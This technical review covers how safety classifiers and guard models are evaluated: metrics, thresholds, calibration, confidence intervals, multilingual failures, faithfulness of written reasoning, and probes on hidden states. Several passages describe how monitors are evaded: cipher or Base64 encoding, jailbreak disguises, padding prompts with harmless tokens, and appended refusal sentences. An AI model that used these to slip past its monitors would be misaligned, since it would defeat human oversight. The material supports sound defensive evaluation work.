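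McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC isn't generally better than AUROC for rare classes, although many researchers prefer it. AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common, so for a safety classifier it might give more weight to progress on a frequent harm than on a rare one. Both metrics require scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports neither, because several commercial moderation services return a verdict without a score.

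For deployment, recall at a fixed low false positive rate is usually more informative. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier catches within that limit. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this measure for a guard model before and after further training. It measures false positives on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and recall on 105 harmful requests that the guarded model had answered.

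| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, original guard | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Recall, one retrained version | 47% | 81% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the retrained guard's recall is 30 points higher than the original guard's. At 0.5%, it is 73 points higher, and the original guard detects few of the harmful requests. These requests are probably harder to detect than most, since the chatbot did not refuse them, so recall on all harmful requests may well be higher.

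Very low false positive rates are difficult to measure because even a few unsafe texts in a supposedly harmless dataset can inflate them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives rates between 0.01% and 0.28% for several classifiers on such datasets, and warns that the datasets may include a few unsafe texts. If a researcher sampled the million-prompt stream and assumed that every prompt was safe, a perfect classifier would flag 0.1% of the sample and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. At rates this low, someone has to read the flagged texts to check whether they are actually safe.

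### Choosing a threshold

A developer should choose the threshold using texts that are in neither the training set nor the test set. One method starts from a target false positive rate. For a target of 1%, the developer scores 5,000 safe texts and sets the threshold at the 51st-highest score, so that exactly 50 texts score above it. The false positive rate on new texts can still differ from the target, as researchers found in a matched study of probes and guard models, which is described later.

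The comparison is also unfair if only one classifier has its thresholds tuned this way. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes another Polish classifier, which at first seemed to beat Bielik Guard on F1 averaged over harm categories. The lead disappeared when both models' thresholds were tuned on the same data.

A target rate has to come from somewhere, and it should reflect what the errors cost. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderation models, uses a simple formula. If a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost per text is

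R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + πλ × (1 − recall)

In the million-prompt stream, the example classifier causes 9,990 false alarms and 50 misses. Suppose a higher threshold reduces recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, giving 999 false alarms and 200 misses. The change avoids 8,991 false alarms but adds 150 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about 60 false alarms.

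Having no filter is also an option. At the lower threshold, the example classifier raises about 10.5 false alarms for each unsafe prompt it catches, so it is worth running only if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Hu leaves out the no-filter option and finds that OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, has the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of texts are harmful. By his formula, with a 5% base rate and equal weights for misses and false alarms, the weighted error per text is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.05 for no filter.

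*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes a similar approach to probes for Google's Gemini models. It describes choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts weighted ten times as heavily as the miss rate. These weights apply to rates rather than to individual errors, so a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, there are 999 safe prompts for every unsafe one, and one miss counts about as much as 100 false alarms.

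The main reason to give each harm category its own threshold is that the consequences of false alarms and misses differ between categories. In the school's homework filter, a false alarm about self-harm takes a few minutes of a teacher's time, while a miss could be fatal. A missed swear word matters much less. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for each label on held-out data. It tunes high-risk categories for recall and categories with many legitimate uses to avoid false alarms. Scores also run higher in some categories than in others, so a single threshold can be strict for one and lax for another.

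False alarms add up across categories. If a classifier has 14 categories and each wrongly flags 1% of safe texts, together they flag about 13% of safe texts if the errors are independent, and up to 14% otherwise. A developer who wants an overall rate of 1% therefore needs a much lower rate in each category.

The held-out data must also contain safe texts. Górski and colleagues fitted thresholds on Gadzi Język, where 97% of the prompts concern crime, and the resulting classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Refitting on balanced data fixed this but lowered recall on adversarial prompts.

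A threshold can also stop working when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes that keep the same weights and threshold while the developer updates the language model they read. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts about 2.2 times as often. After an update to Mistral-7B, it flagged them about a quarter as often but missed more unsafe prompts. Four smaller updates made little difference. It seems safest to reset the threshold after every update.

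### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. Of the texts that it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

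Guard models tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, and even the better-calibrated models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T fitted on held-out data. Hu tried it on six general-purpose models and found best values of T from 2.7 to 9.0. With T = 9, a score of 99% becomes 62%. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. It doesn't change the ranking of the texts, so it can't improve AUROC or make a classifier better at separating safe texts from unsafe ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful texts even though it had the lowest ECE of the models in Hu's main ranking.

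Calibration makes it easier to weigh misses against false alarms. If p is a trustworthy probability that a text is unsafe, and a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging the text is worthwhile when p is above 1 / (1 + λ). If λ is 60, the threshold is 1.6%.

But a score is calibrated for a particular base rate. Half the texts in Hu's test sets are harmful. Suppose a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate on such a set. If unsafe texts fall to 0.1% of the total but otherwise look the same, we have to multiply those odds by the new base-rate odds, 0.001 / 0.999, which gives a probability of 0.9%. An operator who applied the 1.6% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag far too many texts.

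### Averages called "macro" and "weighted"

Many papers report an average F1 under a name that can mean several things. Macro F1 is, in standard usage, the mean of the F1 scores for each class, and both *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) use it this way. For a safety classifier, it is the average of the F1 for finding unsafe texts and the F1 for finding safe ones. Weighted F1 usually weights this average by the size of each class. In the million-prompt stream, F1 is 0.16 for the unsafe class and 0.995 for the safe class, so macro F1 is 0.58 and weighted F1 is 0.99.

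Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is useful because ordinary F1 can favour a model that flags nearly everything. In Hu's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of safe texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of safe texts and missed 54% of harmful ones. Those rates imply an ordinary F1 of about 0.67 for Llama and 0.59 for OLMo. Hu's macro F1 reverses the order, with 0.44 for Llama and 0.64 for OLMo.

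Three guard-model papers from 2026 use these names differently. Zaratiana and colleagues describe GLiGuard's benchmark results as "macro-averaged F1", but the results can't be averages over the two classes. SimpleSafetyTests has no safe prompts, so if a classifier misses any prompt, its F1 for the safe class is zero and its class average can't exceed 50. GLiGuard scores 97.7. The scores listed for other models also match the ordinary F1 that other papers give for them.

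HaloGuard's "Macro-F1 across benchmarks" is the unweighted mean of seven ordinary F1 scores. The 4B model's mean is 92.1 and GLiGuard's is 87.7, but GLiGuard's covers only five prompt benchmarks. The 4B model's mean on those five would be 94.4.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also averages F1 over benchmarks, but weights each benchmark by its number of texts and calls the result "Weighted F1". ToxicChat supplies 2,853 of the 6,956 prompts, so it gets 41% of the weight, while SimpleSafetyTests gets 1.4%. The unweighted means below come from the paper's published scores.

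| Model | Weighted by number of texts | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RealGuard 8B | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 83.7 | 87.1 |

Llama Guard 3's score rises by 11 points when every benchmark counts equally, and RealGuard and Qwen3Guard swap ranks. Both weightings are reasonable, but neither is based on what an operator's users write.

For classifiers with several harm categories, micro F1 pools the decisions for all categories before computing a single score, so a common category can dominate it. On Górski and colleagues' test split of Gadzi Język, a program that assigned every prompt only the crime category would have a micro F1 of 0.91 but a mean F1 of about 0.2 over the five categories.

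### Uncertainty in small test sets

A score from a test set is an estimate, and it would change with a different sample of texts. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion p̂ measured on n texts is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n). Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found it unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, which is where good classifiers are. If a classifier catches all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if its recall were certainly 100%. Both Anglin and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval:

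(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose the example classifier catches 95 of the 100 prompts. Then p̂ = 0.95, z²/2n = 0.019 and the square root is 0.0239, so the interval is (0.969 ± 0.047) / 1.038, or 88.8% to 97.8%. Another classifier that caught 91 could easily be just as good. If the classifier catches all 100, the interval is 96.3% to 100%.

For recall, n is the number of unsafe texts, however large the whole test set is. For the false positive rate, n is the number of safe texts, and the uncertainty in this rate can matter more than the uncertainty in recall. If the 1% rate comes from 10 false alarms among 1,000 safe texts, the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. In the million-prompt stream, that range gives a precision between 5% and 15%. Even if a classifier flags none of 1,000 safe texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3% or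 0.4%.

The confidence interval for F1 has no equally simple formula, so the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement, computes F1 on each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Anglin suggests first adding one or two imaginary texts to each cell of the confusion matrix, which makes the interval more accurate when the sample is small.

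These methods assume that the texts are independent. Six translations each of 100 prompts carry less information than 600 separate prompts, so the bootstrap should resample all the translations of a prompt as a group. Repeating the training doesn't show how much a score would change on other test texts. Liu and colleagues report the variation in RealGuard's scores over three training runs, but all three runs used the same test texts.

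### What to report

A useful report on a safety classifier would include:

- The four counts of the confusion matrix for each test set and harm category. Readers can calculate precision, recall and any version of F1 from them.
- The policy behind the labels, and an estimate of how many labels are wrong, since wrong labels cap the score. If the classifier applies several policies, each needs its own results, because exact match over all of them hides the error rate on any one.
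- The threshold or mode, and the data used to choose it.
- Recall at false positive rates of, for example, 0.1% and 1%, with the false positives measured on ordinary traffic. The rate on safe texts that look harmful belongs in a separate figure.
- Precision over a range of plausible base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for fraud detectors, because operators seldom know the true rate.
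- Calibration error, if anyone will treat the scores as probabilities, and the base rate of the data used to measure it.
- A confidence interval for each main figure, with the number of unsafe and safe texts behind it.
- The formula for any average, and the individual scores that went into it.

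## What a final score leaves out

Imagine a test set of 1,000 requests. The 500 unsafe ones all contain the word "kill", as in "Help me kill my business partner", and the 500 safe ones, such as "How do I bake sourdough bread?", never do. One classifier judges what the user is trying to achieve. Another flags every text that contains "kill". Both get all 1,000 right, so they have the same confusion matrix and the same precision, recall and F1. Two more requests would separate them:

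| Request | Correct label | Intent classifier | "Kill" classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| "Help me poison my business partner" | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

A larger or more realistic test set may not reveal the difference. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 0.1% of real requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of them. If it contains one, the two accuracy figures differ by 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

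A classifier can get a high score from the words in a prompt alone. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained a classifier that sees only which words and word pairs a prompt contains. On new prompts from familiar sources, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, against 1.00 for Llama Guard 3. On prompts reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and vice versa, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.81. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that guard models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful reply makes them classify it as safe.

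### Alarming words and matched pairs

The simplest way to check whether a classifier relies on keywords is to test it on harmless texts that contain alarming words. XSTest was built for this purpose. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 92.9 on XSTest for its own small classifier and concludes that the classifier relies on context instead of superficial word cues.

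F1 is a poor measure for this purpose, because XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts. If the evaluation used all 450 prompts, an F1 of 92.9 could mean about 30 false alarms and no misses, or no false alarms and about 26 misses. Only the first would suggest a problem with alarming words. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 62. The false positive rate on the 250 harmless prompts is more informative, as long as the report also gives the miss rate on the harmful ones.

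A classifier can also learn the harmless uses of some words but not of others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), written by employees of a company that builds moderation systems, discusses results from HateCheck, a public set of short hateful and harmless texts. Some of these texts use the same slur, either as an attack or with pride or affection about the speaker's own group. The four classifiers in the original HateCheck study got only about 18% to 40% of these harmless uses right, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They were probably trained on many examples of friendly swearing and few of reclaimed slurs. A good result on XSTest may likewise show only that a classifier has learned the harmless uses of words like "kill".

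The opposite test uses harmful texts with no alarming words. HateCheck includes hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Across eleven languages, four learned classifiers missed between 1% and 77% of them, and a simple word list missed between 54% and 100%.

The counterfactual pairs described earlier combine both tests. It helps to count a pair as correct only if both labels are right. A classifier that gives both texts in each pair the same label gets 50% of the texts right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each text would get 25% of the pairs right.

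When the harmful and harmless texts match as groups but not one to one, a researcher can add the miss rate to the false positive rate. The sum is 0 for a perfect classifier and about 1 for one whose output doesn't depend on what distinguishes the groups. Changing the threshold doesn't help the second classifier, because it only trades one kind of error for the other. Mishra and colleagues tested 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests disguised with the same kinds of jailbreak. The sum for Llama Guard 3 was 0.50, so it could still partly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, although the disguise hid much of the difference.

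The two texts in each *HaloGuard 1.0* pair must differ in some words, so a classifier could learn that "investigator" or "statute" means safe. The paper's claim that its pairs leave intent as the only thing a classifier can use is therefore too strong. Each set of pairs rules out the shortcuts its writers thought of, but may introduce new ones.

A classifier that reads a single message cannot tell some harmful cases from harmless ones because, as with the nurse's question, the text doesn't contain the information that decides the label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise present.

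### Translation

Translating a text should not change its label, so if a classifier flags a request in English but not an accurate translation of it, at least one of the two classifications is wrong. A developer can find such cases without reference labels.

The largest recent study of this kind, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tests whether chat models refuse harmful requests, but its method would also work for classifiers that detect such requests. The researchers used 315 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. They sent each prompt ten times to each of 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of 300 replies. In 93% to 97% of cases, they agreed with GPT-5.2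 on whether the reply was safe.

A raw failure rate doesn't show whether the model, the language or the individual prompt is responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a model from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(safe reply) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

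- θⱼ, the general safety of model j, and δⱼₗ, an adjustment for that model in language l
- βᵢ, the difficulty of prompt i in English, and γₗ, the general difficulty of language l
- τᵢₗ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones

Only the total of these terms affects the prediction, so the data alone cannot separate γ from τ. The researchers assume that most values of τ are close to zero, and fix the scale using 40 prompts that behave similarly in every language. With these assumptions, the fitted model predicted results fairly well (AUROC 0.875) for a language left out of the fitting. But for a model family left out of the fitting, looking up the average result for each prompt in each language worked slightly better.

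Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. The 22 probably represent only six or seven distinct models, because they include the same models at several sampling settings. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Failure to understand Bengali doesn't seem to explain this difference, since only 2.2% of the Grok replies that the researchers checked showed incomprehension.

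The effect of language varied a great deal between prompts. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. The largest gaps tended to be on prompts about theft, weapons and other physical harms.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but some of the most extreme values came from mistranslations. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing one. Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an American slur with no local equivalent. A developer who translates a test set should have a native speaker read the prompts with the biggest differences before blaming the classifier.

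Evidence on guard models is patchier. HaloGuard's good results in English hid its false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, described earlier. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that two guard models from 2025 missed 72% and 77% of implicit hate in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, which is how many people type it. But when Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on TRACE, 17 had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The Chinese prompts were not translations of the English ones, so they may have been easier.

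Comparing many languages also produces apparent differences by chance. If a classifier's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and each test has 100 texts, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 points on average. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that it takes about 200 texts per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

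### Asking for evidence

Another approach is to have the classifier identify which part of the text led to its verdict. TRACE scores this evidence as well as the label. Wu and colleagues gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four reasoning models and selected 5,000 combinations of a prompt, a reasoning trace and a reply. Three larger models labelled each prompt, trace and reply, and copied out a passage to support each label. Wu and colleagues kept the majority label, and human annotators took over when none of the models that chose it had quoted the text exactly.

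The 18 guard models belong to nine families. Only three of these families explain their verdicts, so only those three have evidence scores. The measure, TokenF1, counts the words that the guard's evidence e′ shares with the reference evidence e:

TokenF1 = 2 × shared words / (words in e′ + words in e)

The best model was the larger YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba.

| Part of the exchange | F1 for the label | TokenF1 for the evidence |
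|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 88.3 | 11.7 |
| Reasoning trace | 84.3 | 14.9 |
| Final reply | 86.1 | 13.7 |

Wu and colleagues describe cases in which a guard model gave the right label but its explanation failed to point to the harmful passage. They conclude that guard models struggle to identify evidence, but their scores probably exaggerate the problem, because they seem to compare the whole explanation with a short quotation. If a 100-word explanation includes the full 10-word passage, the TokenF1 is 2 × 10 / 110, or only 18%. A fairer test would require the guard to answer with just a quotation.

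TRACE also tests how well a guard identifies the harm category. PolyGuard 8B, a multilingual guard model, had the highest F1 for labelling prompts (91.2), but only 16.6 for identifying their categories. Some of this gap may come from having to use an unfamiliar list of categories. The larger YuFeng-XGuard scored 53.2 for identifying categories and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 62.3, so models with good verdicts can differ widely in how well they identify the type of harm.

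The overall label scores hide failures too. WildGuard's F1 on prompts was 86.4, but it was zero on prompts encoded with a cipher or Base64, meaning it missed every unsafe one. The safe prompts in TRACE come mostly from ordinary conversations, and the unsafe ones from a collection of attacks. A classifier could therefore do well on prompts partly by recognising each source's style.

Even a perfect quotation would show only that the guard can find the harmful passage, which may not have determined its verdict. A researcher could test whether it did by removing the passage and running the guard again, as Oesterling and colleagues did with the concepts in their annotators' rules.

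### Written reasoning

Many newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, and an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. *MARS* (2026), a paper on malware analysis, summarises two influential experiments on faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues found that explanations can leave out factors that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning text and found that models' reliance on it varies by task and by model.

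A guard model's reasoning sometimes contradicts its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then output "safe", or that describe a request as permissible and then output "unsafe". In such cases the reasoning did not determine the verdict. Wang and colleagues trained a model to avoid these contradictions, and its average F1 on five prompt test sets was 81.6, compared with 80.8 for the best earlier reasoning guard in their comparison.

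However, reasoning that is consistent with a guard's verdict isn't necessarily faithful to how the guard reached it. To produce the training data, Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the correct label and asked it to write reasoning that led to that label. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), other developers sometimes do this too. A guard trained on such examples may learn to write good justifications for verdicts it reaches in some other way. For example, the "kill" classifier could attach a sensible paragraph about violent intent to every correct flag in the test set at the start of this section.

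RealGuard explicitly separates its explanations from its decisions by using a separately trained decoder that writes explanations only on request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can help a reviewer without accurately describing what caused the decision, and that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a similar one. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. Suppose the "kill" classifier flags a murder request and explains that the user wants to hurt someone. An observer who believed this would wrongly expect the classifier to label the Python question safe. The test measures whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour, which is what most operators need. However,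 a model could pass it with an explanation that doesn't describe its internal process.

There is no direct way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions and that conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### The argument for looking inside

If neither labels nor explanations reliably reveal a classifier's rule, its hidden states might. The argument has two premises:

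1. Any finite set of test results fits more than one rule, and those rules give different labels to some texts outside the test.
2. A classifier's hidden states contain evidence about which rule it follows, beyond its verdicts on the test.

Therefore, inspecting the hidden states can separate rules that the test results cannot.

A score on a finite test cannot identify a unique rule, because changing a rule's classification of one text outside the test produces a different rule with the same score. Most other rules with the same score are too strange to worry about, but a keyword rule is a realistic one.

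The claim about hidden states is less secure. A model can represent something without using it, so the "kill" classifier might have hidden states that distinguish murder from programming and still base its verdict on the word. Hidden states can also differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. Two copies of a model trained from different random starting points will have different hidden states, even if they give the same verdict on every possible text. To support the conclusion, a researcher has to find an internal difference that affects the classifier's decisions.

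In *DANGERLENS* (2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues looked directly for internal differences between models that behave alike, although they studied chat models and not classifiers. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models. One version learned to refuse 1,000 harmful requests. The other first learned to comply with the same requests and then received the same refusal training. Afterwards, both versions complied with fewer than 0.5% of HarmBench's requests on average.

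The researchers then examined the models' hidden states while the models were writing their replies. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state in a middle layer would affect the final output and lists the 20 tokens that the state favours most. Another language model counted the tokens that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without being shown which version each list came from. When one of the 4-billion-parameter models refused a request about deceiving people, for example, "phishing" appeared in some of the lists.

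The versions with a harmful past had slightly more of these tokens on average at all three sizes. The difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter models, at 0.106 tokens per list, or about one extra token in every nine or ten lists. With a simpler lens that skips the Jacobian step, the difference fell by about half or more in the two larger models and disappeared in the smallest. The word "phishing" appeared in only 5 of the 72 lists for that request, and the researchers chose the example after seeing that the model used the word later.

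Yang and colleagues also trained both versions on a small amount of new harmful data. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with earlier harmful training complied with 44.8% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 32.9% for the other version. After 1,000 examples, the two rates were almost equal. The models therefore differed in a way that was not visible in their refusals. It is less clear whether the lens detected the cause of this difference. The 4-billion-parameter models had the largest gap on both measures, but three model sizes are too few to establish a link.

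### A better test or a better instrument

The main objection to internal inspection is that a better test set may reveal the same differences with less effort. Anyone who can describe two rival rules can usually write a text that the rules would classify differently. The Python question is enough to distinguish the two classifiers at the start of this section, and running it takes a second and requires no access to the model's weights. Even in the DangerLens experiment, the clearest evidence of a hidden difference came from behaviour after further training.

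Inspecting a model's internals is more useful when nobody has thought of the rival rule the model might be using. But a probe has the same weakness as the test it is meant to improve on, because it learns from a finite set of labelled examples that many different properties could separate. A probe trained on murder requests and bread recipes might itself learn to detect "kill", and researchers later found failures of this kind.

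Mishra and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of 15 chat models reveal more about harm than the text alone. They trained probes and text-only classifiers on the same examples and tested them on 2,248 reworded prompts. The best text-only classifier, which used a general-purpose sentence embedding, had an AUROC of 0.811, against 0.809 for the best probes that read the end of the request. Probes that read the last token before the reply could detect more, but their scores largely followed the model's own decision to refuse, so they can't be used as a separate judgment of harm to check that decision.

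This experiment measured how well probes detect harm, which differs from testing whether they can reveal a classifier's rule. The hidden states did help in two cases. When a harmful request came with a persuasive justification, a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the comparable text-only classifier, and it was ahead on all 15 models. Probes also did much better on harmless prompts with alarming words. When thresholds were set to flag no more of those prompts than the chat model refused, probes caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, while the text-only classifier caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the chat models refused only 4% of them.

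Internal readings can also give developers new ideas for tests. If a reading suggests that a classifier's score jumps at the word "kill" whatever comes next, a developer can write 50 harmless sentences containing the word and count the false alarms to see whether the jump matters.

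## Reading safety from a model's hidden states

Most attempts to read safety from inside a language model use probes, and nearly all researchers train them by the same few steps. Differences in the details of those steps explain many of the disagreements about where in a model the safety signal is.

### Training a probe

1. Collect texts labelled safe or unsafe and run each one through the language model. The model's weights don't change, and it doesn't have to write a reply.
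2. Save the hidden states at one layer. A text of T tokens gives T vectors of D numbers each.
3. Reduce these to a single vector z, either by averaging over the tokens or by keeping only the last token's vector.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from z.
5. Repeat for other layers, and keep the layer with the best score on held-out texts. The final test needs a further set of texts, because the best of many layers will have been partly lucky.

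The linear classifier gives each of the D numbers a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The weights w₁ to w_D form a direction in hidden-state space, and w₀ sets the point along it where the verdict changes. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, finds the weights that minimise the average of −log P(correct label) over the training texts.

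A probe has so many weights that it can easily fit its training texts by chance. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear classifier can almost always separate 4,000 texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore judge the probe on held-out texts and add a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty, based on the sum of the squared weights, shrinks them all, while an L1 penalty, based on the sum of their absolute values, sets many of them to exactly zero.

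Some researchers calculate the direction by subtracting one average from another instead of fitting it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state of harmless questions from that of harmful ones, using pairs such as "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and "How do I build a birdhouse at home?".

### An example with two numbers

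Suppose a model's hidden state for each text had only two numbers. The first rises with the text's harmfulness, and the second depends mostly on its length. Here are eight texts with scores from two classifiers, where a positive score means "unsafe".

| Hidden state | Label | Difference of averages | Adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | Unsafe | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| (5, 6) | Unsafe | 9.5 | 15.25 |
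| (4, 2) | Unsafe | **−1.5** | 8.25 |
| (4, 10) | Unsafe | 14.5 | 10.25 |
| (0, 4) | Safe | −9.5 | −15.25 |
| (2, 4) | Safe | −3.5 | −3.25 |
| (1, 0) | Safe | −14.5 | −10.25 |
| (1, 8) | Safe | **1.5** | −8.25 |

The unsafe texts average (4, 6) and the safe ones (1, 4), so the difference is (3, 2). With the threshold halfway between the averages, the score is s = 3z₁ + 2z₂ − 17.5. This gets two texts wrong, a short unsafe one and a long safe one.

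The trouble is that the second number varies a lot within each class. Its variance is 8, against 0.5 for the first number, so a gap of 2 between the averages means little. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this. If μ is the average for each class and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

The two numbers don't vary together here, so this amounts to dividing the gap in each number by that number's variance, which gives 3 / 0.5 = 6 and 2 / 8 = 0.25. The new score, s = 6z₁ + 0.25z₂ − 16.25, classifies all eight correctly.

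The improvement is smaller on real hidden states. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports that LDA raised average F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points over the difference of averages. LDA also requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has over eight million distinct entries for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Without a correction for this large number of estimates, F1 on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.3 to 61.3.

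### One token or all of them

Averaging hidden states across all tokens can dilute a short harmful passage. A 20-token harmful sentence in a 1,000-token prompt supplies only 2% of the average. The last token's state can reflect the whole prompt, but an attacker can try to obscure the harmful content by adding harmless text at the end. When Mohammad and Bayazıt appended 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, F1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5.

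On ordinary prompts, their classifier did better with the last token than with the average, by 2.1 to 2.6 points on three models. This advantage may not hold for other kinds of probe, because the rest of their method was designed around the last token.

A probe can read a reasoning model's hidden states before or after the model reasons. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the last token of the prompt with the token that ends the reasoning. Using the later token improved F1 by at most half a point on Qwen3 models larger than 1.7 billion parameters and lowered it on smaller ones. The extra computation hardly seems worthwhile for judging a prompt.

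### SIREN

SIREN, the probe-based classifier from Jiao and colleagues, applies the basic procedure to every layer and then combines the layers. Its inputs are the hidden states and the activations of each layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately), both averaged over the tokens.

Training has four stages. For each layer, Jiao and colleagues fit a linear probe with an L1 penalty, choosing the weights that minimise

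average loss + λ Σ |wⱼ|

They then convert the weights to shares of the total, |wⱼ| / Σ |wₖ|, sort them, and keep the fewest neurons (positions in the vector) whose shares add up to more than a threshold η. If five neurons had shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%, a threshold of 60% would keep the first two.

Next, each layer gets a weight based on the F1 of its probe on validation data:

αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

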